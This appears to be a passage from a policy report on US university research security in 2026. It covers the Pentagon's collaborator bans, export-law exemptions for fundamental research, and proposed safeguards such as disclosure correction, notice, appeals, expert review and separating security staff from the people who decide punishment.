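The exemption for fundamental research has two parts. Export law largely leaves publishable results alone, and funders have mostly let scientists choose their own partners. The changes of 2026 mainly affect the choice of partners. A ban on collaborators restricts how scientists conduct research, whereas in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service could still write that research security policies generally did not restrict the conduct or results of unclassified research.

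Congress's ban covers institutions on the Section 1286 list. The Pentagon then extended it to 12 more lists through department policy. The House Select Committee on China praised the extension as a "long-sought reform" in *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026).

The difference could matter in a legal dispute, because NSDD-189 allows restrictions on unclassified research only where a statute provides them. A university could argue that Congress had not authorised a research ban based on the other 12 lists. The Pentagon could reply that it is deciding what to fund and that scientists remain free to publish.

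The Pentagon's ban may also end the work's exemption from export law. JASON, whose members said they were not legal experts, listed limits on who may take part in a project among the controls that end the exemption. The Pentagon still calls the work fundamental research. If JASON is right, Adler might need an export licence before showing some of her Army-funded technology to a foreign student from any university.

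In September 2025, some members of Congress introduced the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, which would extend the ban to all federal money and to any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence, according to Mayer Brown. A proposed amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence act, which Congress did not enact, would have made universities track certain researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities. The amendment addressed a real gap, since people take know-how with them when they change jobs, but it would have tracked scientists whom nobody suspected of anything.

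The case for limits on openness starts from what has changed since 1985. Armies now depend more on civilian technology, university research is closer to commercial products, and China steers basic research towards military needs while restricting what information leaves the country. JASON's members accepted much of this case, though they still thought the principles of NSDD-189 were valid. They warned that China's conduct "may severely limit the benefits" of working with its research organisations.

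Congressional critics also point to individual cases. In February 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had allegedly worked with a Chinese researcher on NASA-funded research, which may have broken the law restricting such work. The professor also held a post at a centre belonging to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. According to the letters, as reported by Mayer Brown, 31 of about 58 joint papers acknowledging Energy Department support were with that centre. Anyone can read the papers, and perhaps none of the work was secret, but taxpayers can reasonably ask why an American agency supported work with a weapons academy.

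It is harder to show that such partnerships gave China something it could not have learned from journals. According to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in December 2025 that the Pentagon would assess the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports. Even a short public summary of the results would give both sides better evidence than a count of joint papers.

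In advice that NSF commissioned, JASON told the agency to weigh the benefits of each control against its harms. Quaggin described NSF's plan for fiscal 2027 as a move away from that kind of balancing.

### Clear rules and a way to correct mistakes

Under any of these designs, someone will have to ask a researcher about a position missing from a form. Several safeguards would make such inquiries fairer, but there is little evidence that they work. The Association of American Universities' long catalogue, *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), records rules and start dates but not results. NSF has planned a programme to fund research on research security, according to COSSA's *JASON Releases Report on NSF’s Pending Research on Research Security Program*.

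Clear rules should come before penalties, as the collapse of the case against Gang Chen showed. In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress told a White House working group to recommend how universities could fix problems before agencies cancelled their grants, the Congressional Research Service noted. By February 2026, the main science agencies had also all adopted common disclosure forms, according to AAU.

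Institutions have supplied most of NIH's new cases since 2020, but their share grew because the FBI and NIH's own staff supplied far fewer. Institutions reported about ten cases a year both before and after that date, so the figures don't show that clearer rules encourage self-reporting.

Agencies made training compulsory at different times, which allows a better test. The Energy Department began requiring it in May 2025, NSF in December 2025 and NIH in May 2026. Researchers could compare how often each agency's applicants left out ties before and after the requirement began. If training works, omissions should fall first at the Energy Department and last at NIH.

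Researchers also need a safe way to correct old disclosure forms. A funder could publish fixed terms that let anyone who corrects a form before an inquiry begins keep their grant, unless they stole something or the tie they left out would have made them ineligible. Prosecutors would have to agree to the terms too, because a funder's promise does not bind them.

A reporting programme for American pilots offers universities a possible model. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to NASA, which removes their names and does not regulate pilots. Since the 1970s, those who report within ten days have generally avoided a penalty, and the programme has collected more than two million reports. A scientist who admits she forgot to declare a Chinese grant has more to fear than a pilot does, so universities might get more corrections if she could first speak in confidence to an adviser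 who does not investigate anyone.

### Notice, expert review and limits on security staff

A useful notice would tell the researcher which tie is in question, what evidence the funder has, which rule applied on the date of the form and how long she has to reply. The defence act for fiscal 2024 moves towards this by requiring the Pentagon to notify anyone it suspects of knowingly engaging with entities on the Section 1286 list, and by setting up an appeals procedure, according to AAU. A right of appeal does little if people don't know about it or are afraid to use it. No researcher had used NIH's appeals process on their own, so it provides no evidence about whether appeals correct mistakes.

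Investigators can't promptly notify everyone they investigate, because telling a suspected recruited insider about an inquiry would give him time to destroy evidence. In those cases they could delay notice, provided that someone outside the investigation approved the delay and set a date to review it.

Someone who knows the field should examine technical evidence before anyone acts on it. The reviewer should not be a rival or a close collaborator of the person under suspicion. In Xiaoxing Xi's case, experts explained the mistake only after his arrest. In 2019, JASON found that officials had interpreted ordinary sharing as theft in some cases, such as when a professor helped a former junior colleague set up a laboratory abroad. Expert review can catch mistakes like these, but these examples don't establish how often it would change a decision.

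Limits on data matter more as agencies share what they find. AAU says the Pentagon's plans for 2026 include automated vetting and monitoring tools, along with the shared store of risk reviews. If software confuses Adler with someone of the same name, every Pentagon office could see the error. She should be able to see and correct the entry, and the Pentagon should delete it once someone has disproved it. NSF already bars its staff from searching by nationality, but it has not shown publicly how much this reduces false matches.

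Finally, the people who look for threats should not also decide on punishment. In its 2024 plan for NSF, JASON gave security experts an advisory role and left funding decisions with the science divisions. A university could divide the work the same way. If Zhao began copying the Army project's files, the security office could suspend his server access within an hour, while a separate panel would decide whether he had broken a rule and what should happen to him.

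The Commerce Department's internal security unit, which first questioned Sherry Chen, shows what can go wrong when investigators have too little supervision. A separate panel needs time to learn the facts and may never see classified evidence. But the separation lets the security office act quickly on weak evidence, because a suspended account is easier to restore than a lost career.
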